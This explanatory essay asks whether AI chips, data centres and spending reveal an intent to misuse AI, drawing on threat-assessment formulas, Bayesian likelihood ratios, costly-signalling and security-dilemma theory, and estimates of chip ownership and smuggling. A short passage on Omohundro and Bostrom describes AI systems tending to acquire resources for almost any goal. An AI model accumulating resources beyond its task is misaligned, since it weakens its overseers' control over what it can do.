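# Capability and resource indicators as evidence of intent to misuse AI

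## What is being inferred when resources are taken as evidence of intent?

Capability and resource indicators are measurable facts about what an actor has, such as the AI chips it owns, the data centres it runs, the money it spends, or the gap between its best models and a rival's. The actor may be a state, such as the United States or China, or a company that builds AI systems. Governments, analysts and AI companies use these indicators to work out what the actor could do. More contentiously, they also use them to infer what it wants, and in particular whether it intends to use AI against others. American intelligence agencies reasoned similarly during the Cold War, when they judged Soviet plans partly from Soviet missiles, and several of the tools for checking this kind of inference come from intelligence work.

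Take a simple case. A country builds several very large data centres for AI, and a commentator concludes that it must mean to dominate other countries. At least four claims lie between the buildings and the conclusion:

1. The figure is right. The data centres exist, at roughly the reported size, and hold the chips that the commentator thinks they hold.
2. The resource gives the capability. Chips and electricity turn into AI systems that could help one country dominate another, which also takes skilled staff, data, and an army or agency able to put the systems to work.
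3. The country would use that capability, and would not simply keep it in reserve.
4. It would use it for harm, and not for trade, medicine or its own defence.

An actor's capability is what it can do with the systems, forces and resources it has. Its intent is what it plans to do, or would choose to do if it could. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to harm, coerce or dominate others. Resource indicators are inputs, such as chips, money, electricity and staff, that an observer can measure and takes as a sign of something they cannot see. Data centres supply compute, the processing power available to train and run AI systems.

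Any of the four claims can be false while the others are true. Published figures for AI resources, for example, contain errors. A commentator who is 80% sure of each claim, given the ones before it, should be only about 41% sure of all four together, and one who is 90% sure of each should be about 66% sure. The 41% is the probability that all four claims are true, not the probability that the country is hostile, since a country can be hostile with no data centres at all. Refuting one of the claims therefore removes a reason for suspicion without showing that the country has good intentions.

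Satellite images and purchase records can help establish how big a country's data centres are, and engineers can say something about what the chips make possible. A more exact count of chips does not show whether the country intends to use the resulting capability, or against whom. A commentator can argue carefully about the size of the build-up and leave the claim about intent unstated.

### Why observers count capability and guess intent

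People who assess threats for a living often work with a short formula: threat equals capability times intent. Helen Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces it to what appears to be its source, a 1958 article by J. David Singer on threat perception and armaments. Singer's version was more careful than the slogan:

Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

Because capability and intent are multiplied, perceived threat falls to zero if either one does, so neither a well-armed friend nor an enemy with no means of attack is a threat. Singer was writing about disarmament and proposed reducing capability by having states hand their weapons over to the United Nations. Greenhough points out that the Cold War threat ended because the intent disappeared when the Soviet Union fell. The collapse also considerably weakened the Soviet forces, but thousands of nuclear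 warheads remained after they were no longer feared.

Capability and intent are both an observer's estimates in the formula, and the result has no units; there is no scale for measuring a government's intent. The formula is still useful for tracking how each estimate affects the perceived threat. Suppose an observer gives a country a capability of 1 and an intent of 0.2, both arbitrary, so that the perceived threat is 0.2. If the country doubles its data centres and its capability doubles too, the perceived threat rises to 0.4, although the observer has learnt nothing new about what the country wants. If the observer also treats the build-up as proof of bad intent and raises that term to 0.7, the perceived threat becomes 1.4, seven times the starting value. The observer has then counted the same data centres twice, which is legitimate only to the extent that they are evidence of intent.

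That example involves two different claims, that a capability must be guarded against and that it shows hostile intent. The rise from 0.2 to 0.4 supports the first claim, and a government can act on that claim without believing anything new about its rival's plans, but the further jump to 1.4 needs a separate argument.

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013), a study of how leaders and intelligence services judge adversaries, attributes the heavy reliance on capabilities to practical rather than logical reasons. Intelligence organisations put most of their effort into an adversary's military inventory because they can observe it and track it over time. Large forces are hard to hide because they sit in identifiable bases and have to exercise now and then. The resulting numbers also look scientific to ministers. Agencies have no straightforward method for predicting intentions, but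 governments ask for predictions anyway, so the agencies use the expertise they have. A large data centre is also hard to hide, because it is a big fixed object with a power supply. But a plan to coerce a neighbour might exist only in a few people's heads, and what those people say in public may be true or may be meant to mislead.

This explains the habit without justifying it. Yarhi-Milo deliberately leaves open whether the observers in her cases read their adversaries correctly.

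Yarhi-Milo sets out two better arguments for starting from capability under the name "capabilities thesis". One comes from the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who holds that states must "assume the worst" about each other's intentions because they have no higher authority to protect them. In Singer's terms, this fixes intent at its maximum, so perceived threat rises and falls with capability alone. There is a strong case for this as a rule of caution, because a wrong guess about intent could be fatal. But a government that follows the rule assumes hostile intent before looking at any evidence, so it cannot later claim that its rival's data centres revealed that intent.

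The other argument does make an inference. Charles Glaser, another political scientist, argues that a rival can rationally conclude from a state's military build-up that the state wants to expand for reasons other than security. The build-up works as a costly signal, an action that reveals intent because an actor with other aims would not find it worth taking. The inference therefore depends on how an actor with other aims would have behaved.

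### How far a build-up should move a belief

There is a standard way to put that question in numbers. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how probable the evidence is if the actor is hostile, divided by how probable it is if the actor is not. Bayes' theorem, the basic rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then says:

$$\text{revised odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

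Jack Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, applies the theorem to warnings of attack. It considers the odds of imminent attack versus no attack, and proposes to test the method by replaying past crises using only the evidence available before the outcome was known. According to a summary by Leets (2017), the analysts who took part judged only the likelihood ratio, not the prior odds. This division is sensible because it stops analysts' general suspicion of a country from affecting how they read each new report.

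The numbers in this data centre example are invented. An observer starts with a 20% belief that a country is hostile. A hostile country would have a 95% chance of building large data centres. A benign country would have an 80% chance, because AI is worth money and the country fears falling behind. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.80, or about 1.19. Seeing the data centres therefore raises the observer's odds from 0.25 to about 0.30, which is a probability of about 23%.

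The same calculation is easier to follow with 100 countries, of which 20 are hostile and 80 are benign. Nineteen of the hostile countries and 64 of the benign ones build up. Of the 83 that build up, 19 are hostile, or about 23%. Learning that a country has built up therefore raises the probability that it is hostile from 20% to 23%.

By comparison, a hostile country might be ten times as likely as a benign one to produce some evidence, perhaps genuine orders to prepare an attack. Suppose 20 of 100 countries are hostile. If half of the hostile countries and one in twenty of the benign ones produce such evidence, it turns up in 10 hostile countries and 4 benign ones. Finding it in a country therefore raises the probability that the country is hostile from 20% to about 71%.

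The most important figure in the data-centre case is the 80% chance that a benign country would build on this scale. If that chance were only 20%, the same build-up would raise the probability that the country wants to dominate to about 54%. Anyone who treats data centres as evidence of a wish to dominate therefore has to explain why a country with ordinary aims would not have built them on this scale. Showing that a would-be conqueror needs data centres only supports the 95% figure, which hardly anyone disputes.

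With a likelihood ratio so close to 1, an observer's conclusion also depends mostly on their prior belief. An observer who began at 60% ends at 64%. The two observers started 40 points apart and, after looking at the same buildings and updating correctly, are now 41 points apart. Each may feel that the evidence confirmed what they already thought.

There is one respect in which resources tell an observer rather more. Among the hundred countries, 17 did not build, and only one of those is hostile. Seeing no build-up should cut the belief from 20% to about 6%. On these numbers the absence of data centres is much better evidence of harmlessness than their presence is of hostility. (This assumes that the observer would have seen them.)

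Evidence is diagnostic when its likelihood ratio is far from 1, which means that it separates the hypotheses. The term owes much of its use in intelligence work to Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), which grew out of articles he wrote for internal CIA use between 1978 and 1986. The chapter on *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* uses fever as an example. A doctor can infer from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but can infer little about which illness it is, because so many illnesses cause fever. Similarly, most of the evidence that seems to support a favourite explanation often fits the other explanations just as well.

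The chapter's remedy is a matrix with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. For each item of evidence, the analyst asks how probable it would be under each hypothesis. The chapter's example, which uses made-up evidence, is whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. A public statement by Saddam Hussein has no diagnostic value, since he might promise restraint and then strike, or threaten and do nothing. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents have some diagnostic value because they are more likely if Iraq is planning something.

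For the data centres, the hypotheses might include a wish to dominate, fear of a rival, commercial ambition and national prestige, and the buildings fit all of them. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* recommends giving more weight to evidence that contradicts a hypothesis than to evidence that agrees with it, because the same evidence often agrees with several hypotheses. It also recommends that analysts ask what else they would expect to see if a hypothesis were true, and whether it is missing. Steps that an adversary has not taken to ready its forces can matter more than the steps it has. A country that meant to use AI to subdue its neighbours would presumably have to do more than buy chips. However, the chapter also cautions that a lack of evidence for deception does not disprove it, since a competent deceiver would leave little to find.

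### Counting one decision three times

A defender of resource indicators can fairly reply that no single sign has to prove intent, because several weak signs can add up to a strong case. Zlotnick, in *A Theorem for Prediction*, makes the general point that evidence seldom settles the case for one hypothesis and usually just makes it more or less probable as more comes in.

Several signs can together be stronger evidence of hostility than any one of them if they are independent. Suppose an observer sees that a country has bought many chips, that its spending on AI has risen sharply, and that its data centres draw far more electricity than before. Each sign alone has a likelihood ratio of about 1.19. Multiplying the three gives about 1.67, which raises the observer's probability that the country is hostile from 20% to about 30%.

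But all three may reflect a single decision. A government that decides to build data centres will buy chips, pay for them and plug them in, whatever it wants them for. Spending and electricity use are therefore close to certain once the observer knows about the chips, whether the country is hostile or benign. Each has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and the belief should stay at 23%. If the observer had ten such indicators, all resulting from the same decision, and counted each separately, the belief would rise to 58%. The observer would have gone from doubting the country's hostility to thinking it more likely than not, without learning anything about its aims.

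Indicators often overlap only in part, so together they provide more evidence than one indicator but less than several independent ones. To check whether an indicator adds evidence of intent, an observer can ask whether it could have come out differently while the others stayed the same, and whether hostile and benign countries would differ on it. Correlated indicators can still help confirm a country's resources. If the electricity figures match the reported chip purchases, the observer can be more confident that the data centres are as large as claimed, but no more confident about what the country intends to do with them.

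### Compete, dominate, misuse

So far, "hostile" has meant anything an observer might worry about. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* treats the exact wording of hypotheses as critical, and in arguments about AI, "hostile" covers at least three different hypotheses.

Large data centres are good evidence that a country intends to compete, meaning that it wants to keep up with rivals or get ahead of them. If 95% of countries that want to compete would build them, and only 10% of countries that do not, then an observer who initially saw a 50% chance that a country wants to compete should raise that to about 90% on learning that it has built them.

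An actor intends to dominate if it wants a position from which it can impose its will on others. The ratio of 1.19, or one close to it, applies to this kind of intent, because countries that only want to compete also build data centres.

An intent to misuse AI is a plan to use it to harm, coerce or dominate others. It overlaps with the wish to dominate, but neither implies the other. A state may seek supremacy mainly through its navy or its trade. Fraudsters may plan to misuse AI with a rented model and no data centre, and a government may want to use a modest system against its own dissidents. Misuse on that scale hardly requires a large stock of compute, so having or lacking one is very weak evidence of intent.

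The three claims are easy to confuse. Suppose a company announces an enormous purchase of chips, which does show that it means to compete. A critic then describes the company as seeking dominance, and the discussion moves on to what it will do to people once it has power. People end up holding the two more alarming claims with a confidence that the purchase justified only for the first.

Yarhi-Milo divides states' political intentions into three types, rather than just hostile and benign. Status quo states want to keep their relative position. Expansionist states are determined to extend their power beyond their borders. Opportunistic states would like more power but do not actively seek it, and hold back while the likely losses look high. New resources may reduce those losses. An opportunistic state might build data centres for ordinary commercial reasons, discover years later that it can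 coerce a neighbour with little risk of loss, and then do so. An observer who found no plan to dominate when the data centres were built would have been right, but would still have had reason to keep watching them.

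## When does a build-up reveal what its builder wants?

Glaser's reading of a build-up as a costly signal depends on a difference between words and actions. A government that plans an attack can promise peace as easily as one that does not, so an observer learns nothing from the promise. Andrew Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) gives an extreme example. In 1907, the German kaiser told a reporter from a British newspaper that Germany was building its navy against the Japanese, and the claim only made relations with Britain worse.

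An observer can learn more from actions because they take resources, which the two kinds of government may not be equally willing to spend. Glaser calls a state "greedy" if it wants to expand for reasons other than its own security, and a security seeker if it only wants to protect what it has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large tank force costs 10. It is worth 15 to a greedy state, which can use it to take land, and 6 to a security seeker with weak neighbours. Only the greedy state buys the tanks, so an observer who sees them knows that the state is greedy. If the security seeker instead has a dangerous neighbour, the tanks might be worth 12 to it. Both states would then buy them, and an observer could not tell the two apart.

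The tanks cost 10 in both cases, so a high price is not enough to make a build-up informative. A builder who spends that much usually has a plan, but the spending shows only that they value the result at more than the price. A frightened or commercially minded builder may value it that highly too.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can sink costs, by paying up front for something like mobilising troops, or tie their hands, by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for abandoning. A build-up mostly sinks costs. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. Fearon admits that the reasoning behind this result does not hold in every real case, and treats that as a puzzle.

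Signals of this sort are mainly evidence of resolve, meaning how much a leader cares about an issue. A government that would fight hard to keep its own territory and one that would fight hard to take someone else's are both resolved, so an observer can read a rival's resolve correctly and still not know what the rival wants. Observers also differ in how they read resolve. In a survey experiment with members of Israel's parliament, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) found that both kinds of signal affected judgements of resolve. How credible the members found a signal depended on their foreign policy dispositions rather than on their military or political experience.

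### Why a build-up can rationally cause fear

In Kydd's model, even unbiased observers can become more suspicious when a rival arms. States do not know whether their rival is greedy or how much it fears them. In one of the model's equilibria (patterns of behaviour in which no state would gain by changing its own choice), security seekers that trust their rival do not build, while fearful ones do.

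In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, 20 are greedy and 80 are security seekers. Half of the security seekers trust their neighbours and do not build. The other 40 are afraid and build, as do the 20 greedy countries. A third of the builders are therefore greedy, so an observer who sees a country build should raise the probability that it is greedy from 20% to 33%. The probability rises only because the 40 trusting countries did not build. If all 80 security seekers had been afraid, all 100 countries would have built and the probability would have stayed at 20%.

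How much an observer should learn from a build-up therefore depends on how frightened they think the builder was beforehand. Leaders who know they mean no harm may assume their rival knows it too, and so conclude that it is building up out of greed rather than fear. Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) adds that some possibility that the builder felt safe is enough to start this mistrust. This is one route into the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. In the case of AI, before an observer treats a country's chip purchases as a sign of bad intent, they should ask whether its leaders feared falling behind.

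Kydd also finds that states can show benign aims by not building, and that weak states and those that would lose a lot from an arms race or a war are especially likely to do so. The restraint has to involve some risk, because an aggressive state would readily copy a concession with no military value, making it no better as evidence of benign aims than a verbal assurance.

### Arming beyond what security needs

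Glaser's argument about excess follows from the same reasoning. Once a security seeker is reasonably safe, further weapons are worth little to it. A greedy state may still want them, because each addition lets it take or threaten more. Past some point, only greedy states should find more weapons worthwhile, so an observer who sees a state build beyond it should raise their estimate of that state's greed.

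Suppose a country could defend itself with 100 units of force but builds 300. If 30% of greedy states would build that much and only 5% of security seekers would, the likelihood ratio is 6, and an observer who initially saw a 20% chance that the country was greedy should raise it to 60%. That 40-point shift is much larger than the three-point shift from the data centres in the earlier example.

According to E-IR's *Can the Security Dilemma Ever be Escaped?*, the political scientist Robert Jervis stressed that states disagree about how much capability defence requires, so one state may see offensive intentions in another's forces when they go far beyond what it would itself think adequate. Glaser gives a recent example in *Fear Factor* (2024), an essay in Foreign Affairs. As China's conventional forces grew, the Obama administration moved more American forces to East Asia. China's leaders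 saw the move as hostile because they believed the United States already had enough forces there for its stated purposes, though an American planner could have called the additional forces an extra margin of protection.

Excess can also result from bad judgement. Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, separates build-ups that a state's security environment requires from those that fit it poorly. An observer who finds a poor fit still has to decide whether greed or error explains it. In a summary of his theory for GW Research, Glaser (2011) lists among such errors the American decision to build missiles with several warheads, which he thinks left the United States less secure. An observer with only those missiles as evidence would have had to rule out miscalculation before inferring greed.

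A modest build-up does not rule out hostile intent, because a hostile state that knows how others will interpret an excessive one has a reason to keep its own small enough to pass as a security seeker. The Foreign Affairs essay also points out that some states are both greedy and insecure, and suggests Russia as a possible example. Good evidence that such a state is afraid does not rule out that it also wants its neighbour's land.

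### Testing AI compute

Four features would make a resource better evidence of intent: excess, specialisation for attack, secrecy, and the sacrifice of other goals. Each makes some innocent explanation less likely, but general-purpose AI compute is weak evidence on all four counts.

A defence ministry can at least try to estimate how many tanks a country needs from the length of its border and the size of the army across it. The need for compute has no similar ceiling. In *The GPT Dilemma* (2024), Alan Hickey of the AI company OpenAI cites an estimate that applications built on foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many uses, such as those behind ChatGPT, could help with around half of the tasks in the economy. A country with no military plans could therefore use a great many data centres. Hickey also reports that the compute used to train the most advanced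 models doubled about every ten months between 2015 and 2022, which would multiply it by 64 in five years. At that rate, a data centre that looks absurdly large when a company announces it may be ordinary a few years later. A country's rivals would have better grounds for suspicion if it built far more than it could power, staff or sell, though a bad forecast of demand would also explain that.

Work on dual-use technology, which serves both civilian and military purposes, helps most with specialisation. Hickey builds on a framework by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who describe such technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily other states can tell civilian from military use. Integration is how widely and deeply a technology has spread through both sectors. Technologies with low distinguishability and high integration are the hardest to monitor,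 and Hickey places foundation models in or near that category. He rates distinguishability as very low for algorithms, low for data, low to medium for compute, and high for military hardware.

Compute gets a slightly better rating because outsiders can trace some of it. Only one company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed for advanced chips, and a large training run uses a lot of power and gives off heat that sensors might detect. But this mostly helps an observer establish that someone is training a large model, not why. The same chips are used in phones, games and finance, and compute set aside for climate modelling can also run simulations for military planning. Hickey suggests that battlefield systems need durable, secure and reliable chips more than fast ones, and that a vast stock of the newest chips would therefore not look especially military. He makes an exception for two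 significant uses, intelligence processing and military research, which could rely on ordinary commercial chips.

Hickey uses Aegis, an American missile defence system, as an example of equipment that can be evidence of its owner's intent. It can stop short- and medium-range missiles but does badly against longer-range ones. In Hickey's account, Vladimir Putin supported an American deployment of Aegis in 2009 because it would not have worked well against Russian missiles, which suggested that the concern was Iran. The limits of a general model give much less reassurance, because its owner can cheaply fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Hickey notes that an inspector would learn more from the fine-tuning data than from the huge general dataset used before it. A model fine-tuned on satellite images of missile launchers is better evidence of a military purpose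 than the data centre in which it runs.

Even a clearly military build-up may be driven by fear rather than greed. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* lists reasons why a state that seeks only security might buy offensive weapons: attacking may be much easier than defending, the state may have allies to protect, it may need to retake land lost at the start of a war, and the threat of a counter-attack may deter aggressors. The same could apply to AI for offensive cyber operations. Finding such a system would make a commercial motive much less likely, but an observer would still have to determine whether the builder was driven by fear or greed.

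A hidden build-up looks worse than an open one partly because it is less likely to be meant as a deterrent, since a state that arms to deter wants its rivals to know. But there are strong innocent reasons for secrecy in AI. Companies guard their algorithms and their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) because competitors would copy them. Vaynman and Volpe argue that foreign inspectors are more likely to come across military weaknesses where civilian and military uses are closely integrated. A peaceful government may therefore want to keep inspectors out. Hickey adds that militaries, including those of the United States and China, usually test their applications covertly. It would be stranger for an owner to conceal the existence of a large data centre, since a business normally wants customers and investors to know about its capacity.

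A builder that gives up something it values for a build-up shows that the build-up matters more to it, and observers can ask whether a benign actor would have accepted the same loss. But much of the spending on AI may not be a loss. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) adds reducible costs to Fearon's two mechanisms. The signaller incurs these costs now and can recover them later by doing what it said it would do. In Quek's experiments, even low reducible costs made signals more credible, while the other kinds of cost did so only when they were high.

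A data centre's owner can recover its money by selling AI services, so by Quek's reasoning, the spending makes it more believable that the owner will sell them. The spending would make coercion more believable if coercion were the only way to recover the money. Profit would no longer be a good explanation if a government took chips from paying companies and gave them to its army, or rationed household electricity to keep a training run going. But a government terrified of its rival might make the same sacrifices.

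### Resources help with almost any goal

An argument about AI systems themselves gives a more general reason to expect accumulation to be weak evidence of intent. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that AI systems with very different goals would tend to acquire resources unless their designers prevented it, because more resources make almost any goal easier to reach. Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) as instrumental convergence, the thesis that certain intermediate aims, including getting resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals.

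Both were writing about machines, but their reasoning also applies to governments and companies insofar as they pursue their goals sensibly. A ministry could use more chips whether it wants to cure cancer or subdue a neighbouring country. If nearly all goals lead to the same purchases, those purchases are weak evidence of which goal the buyer has.

Although resources are useful for almost any goal, some goals require more than others, so the size of a build-up is still informative. A hospital network that wants software to read its scans needs only so much compute, and buying more would waste money. Very large purchases are therefore evidence against modest aims and decent evidence that the buyer wants to do something on a large scale. Such aims include running the most profitable company in the world as well as dominating a region.

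A build-up can be a concern even when the builder wishes no one harm. Two such actors may still want the same limited supply of chips, electricity or influence, and either may do better when the other has less.

### The case for judging by capability

Sebastian Rosato argues more fully that states can do little better than follow Mearsheimer's rule of assuming the worst. He makes the case in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014) and in a policy brief based on it for Harvard's Belfer Center, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015). By intentions he means a state's plans about threatening or using force over the medium to long term. He argues that only a handful of people know these plans, and that those people want to keep them secret and can lie if pressed, even in a democracy.

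Rosato argues that observers cannot reliably infer a state's plans from what kind of state it is or how it behaves. Scholars with access to the archives still disagree about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union sought security or hegemony, so a foreign ministry working at the time has little chance of telling. Even knowing the goal would not be enough, since a state that only wants security may plan to get it by eliminating its rivals. Great powers seldom make deep cuts in their arsenals because that could leave them exposed, and delegates at the 1932 World Disarmament Conference could not agree on which weapons were offensive. States also mislead each other, as when an aggressor acts peacefully to put its victim off guard or a peaceful state acts aggressively to scare off attackers.

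Even perfect knowledge of a rival's present plans would not reveal what its next leaders will want, or what its current leaders will want after the balance of power or the available technology has changed. *The Challenge of Studying What China Wants* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point in reply to an article that found continuity in China's stated aims. It argues that even if Beijing's goals have not changed, its tolerance for risk has risen as its capabilities have grown. If so, an observer who tracked only the goals would have missed a change in behaviour that they would have expected from the capability figures.

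High stakes combined with this uncertainty make a strong case for caution. If a government thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival will use AI to do it 100 units of harm, its expected loss is 5 units. A precaution that removes the danger at a loss of 3 units is worth taking, as it would be at any probability above 3%. Yet the government that takes it still thinks there is a 95% chance that the rival won't use AI to do this harm.

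An increase in a rival's capability can give a government good reason to spend more on its defences, even when it gives almost no new reason to think the rival hostile. Suppose the rival builds data centres that double the harm it could do, from 100 to 200. With the likelihood ratio of 1.19 from the earlier example, the data centres also raise the probability of attack from 5% to about 6%, so the expected loss rises from 5 to nearly 12. It would have risen to 10 even if the probability had not changed.

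The difference matters most when the proposed response would do serious harm. A 5% chance of the original harm of 100 cannot justify a preventive war (an attack made now to stop a rival from becoming too strong later) that would cause a harm of 40. The probability would have to exceed 40%, even if the war were certain to remove the danger. Officials who begin by arguing for a minor precaution and come to speak of the rival as an enemy may end up supporting measures that their evidence never justified. Assuming the worst has the same effect immediately, because it sets the probability at 100%. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* argues that this is illogical, because a state with no new information about its rival should not change its estimate of the rival's motives.

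The calculation also depends on what the precaution does. If it only halves the risk, it saves 2.5 and is not worth 3. If it removes the original danger but frightens the rival enough to create a new 3% chance of an equally bad conflict, it saves only 2 and is still not worth 3.

### Can a government learn enough?

Glaser, Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen debated Rosato's article with him in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015). Haas and Owen are known for work on how ideology affects whom states trust and fear, a kind of evidence Rosato discounts. In his brief, Rosato classes Germany and four other great powers as liberal, and points out that Germany fought all four in the First World War. The example counts against any rule that like-minded states are safe from each other, but it doesn't show whether a shared ideology makes war less likely.

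Glaser's theory and Kydd's model conflict with Rosato's view of how much a state needs to know. In the GW Research article, Glaser grants that a state will usually be uncertain about its rival's motives, but argues that it can still know something about them. The prospect of Iranian nuclear weapons worries the United States far more than Britain's existing ones do, because Americans are confident that Britain seeks only security. In Kydd's model, such beliefs can improve because a security seeker can distinguish itself from a greedy state by not building up arms. In Glaser's theory, a state that returns cooperation when it could have armed also gives its rival some evidence that it is not greedy.

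Rosato answers in his brief that great powers have rarely shown meaningful restraint. *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* explains part of the reason: to prove its motives, a security seeker must often take steps that leave it more vulnerable to any aggressor. Rosato kept to his position in a later book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021), which examines cases that other scholars regard as examples of mutual trust, including Britain and the United States from 1895 to 1906 and the two superpowers at the end of the Cold War. He argues that in each case the governments remained acutely uncertain about each other and competed for security as a result.

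He makes a good case that governments rarely become confident of each other's intentions, but many decisions do not require confidence. If better evidence lowers the estimated chance of attack from 5% to 2%, the precaution that costs 3 is no longer worth buying, even though the government is still uncertain. Glaser and Kydd need to show only that evidence can move an estimate by that much, which is far easier than showing that one great power can be sure of another.

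Rosato's reasons for doubting signs of good intentions also apply to signs of hostility. If leaders keep their plans secret, peaceful states sometimes pose as aggressive ones, and outsiders cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, then a rival's data centres, like its speeches, are a poor guide to its intentions.

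## What do AI resource figures measure, and how far can they be trusted?

Many of the public figures on AI chips come from a single research organisation, Epoch AI. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) used its data to compare countries' computing clusters, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses its data on AI companies' revenue and computing costs. Similar numbers in different publications may therefore come from the same estimate. Financial figures come from more varied sources but are often less reliable, because it is easy to mistake an announced plan for actual spending.

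### Counting chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* starts with the revenue that Nvidia and other chip companies report, estimates how many chips they delivered, and assigns the chips to owners using company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports. Because chips differ in speed, Epoch converts them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. A million Google chips that are each 2.3 times as fast as an H100 count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million.

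The conversion uses each chip's rated peak speed. By that measure, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of compute, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* warns that rated speeds may not reflect real performance. The rate of growth also depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6 times.

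Sales figures also include some chips that are not yet running. Chip companies record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers, and installing the finished servers can take weeks or months more. The compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, so recently sold chips make up a large part of any total.

Epoch has also used customs records to estimate where chips end up. According to figures it published in October 2026, listed in *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself.

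Other methods put China's share between about 5% and 15%. Epoch AI's older dataset of known computing clusters gave China 15% in May 2025 and the United States about three-quarters. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gets about 11% from Epoch's ownership data by measuring compute in gigawatts of power. Measured by speed instead, the chips that China had legally bought or made by the end of 2025 come to only 5 or 6% of the world total, based on the round figures in Epoch's work on smuggling. China's share is probably higher in gigawatts because many of its chips do less computing per watt, partly as a result of American rules that have kept the fastest ones out.

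The Federal Reserve's staff treat the Chinese cluster figures as lower bounds, because the data include only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. But if the dataset also misses American clusters, China's true share could be smaller than 15%, even though its true total is larger than the data show.

### Smuggled chips and rented chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Epoch AI's ownership figures leave out chips smuggled into the country. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips amounted to 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million) by the end of 2025, or roughly a third of China's compute.

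Epoch estimates the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways and combines the results. The first method starts outside China, with indictments and press investigations that allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. Epoch raises that number to account for undetected smuggling, and lowers it because some allegations may be false and some shipments may never have arrived. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year, which could be anywhere from about 200 to 12,000. The first method gives a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000.

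The two results are close, but they are not fully independent because both rely on some of the same reporting. The estimate of how much smuggling is uncovered is also little better than a guess. Epoch uses a median of 25%, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allows for anything from 10% to 80%.

Individual cases are uncertain too. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other roughly 50,000 may have gone to China, but Epoch's model includes the possibility that none did.

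Customs records offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI says this gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggling. Trade records can also disagree for more ordinary reasons, such as goods passing through a third country.

China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories. Including smuggled chips brings the total to 1.5 million using the low smuggling estimate, or 2.8 million using the high one.

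None of these totals includes computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. American rules generally permit such rentals, subject to restrictions on end use and checks against sanctions lists. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, the Chinese government has told domestic technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations, which gives them another reason to compute outside China.

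Suppose a Chinese company rents chips in a Malaysian data centre owned by a firm in Singapore. The chips count as Malaysian by location, Singaporean by ownership and Chinese by use. All three counts are correct, but an export official who wants to know how much compute Chinese developers can reach needs the count by use, which is the hardest to obtain because it depends on the cloud company's customer records.

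### Data centres and electricity

Outsiders can check a large data centre more directly than a chip sale. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the size of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia mainly from satellite images. Analysts look for finished buildings and cooling towers, and take coloured streaks on the cooling fans as a sign that the fans are turning. They estimate the site's power from its cooling equipment. They then estimate its compute from that power, the types of chip Huawei probably installed and what the company has disclosed.

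By this method, Horinger had the computing power of about 81,000 H100 chips in August 2026. Its computing equipment drew 170 megawatts, and the site had cost $6.4 billion. Epoch estimates that Horinger has 7% as much compute as the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The June estimate for Horinger was 41,000, but another building then began operating, so a figure only two months old would have been wrong by half. An observer who relied on the area of cleared land would also have been wrong, because one of the three cleared zones never acquired the cooling capacity typical of AI work.

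Idle capacity is harder to see from above. Epoch multiplies each building's capacity by 76%, the reported share of the area's server racks that are occupied. If every rack were occupied, the same buildings would hold about 107,000 H100-equivalents. An occupied rack may also sit idle, so the 76% doesn't measure how much the chips are used.

Comparing power figures requires knowing what each one covers. The 170 megawatts at Horinger covers computing equipment but not cooling. Epoch's ownership data add up the rated power of the chips alone, and a whole data centre typically draws about twice that. Two accurate figures for the same site could therefore differ by a factor of about two.

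Counting data centres is an even cruder measure, because it gives a small company's server hall the same weight as Colossus 2. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country.

### Company spending and private investment

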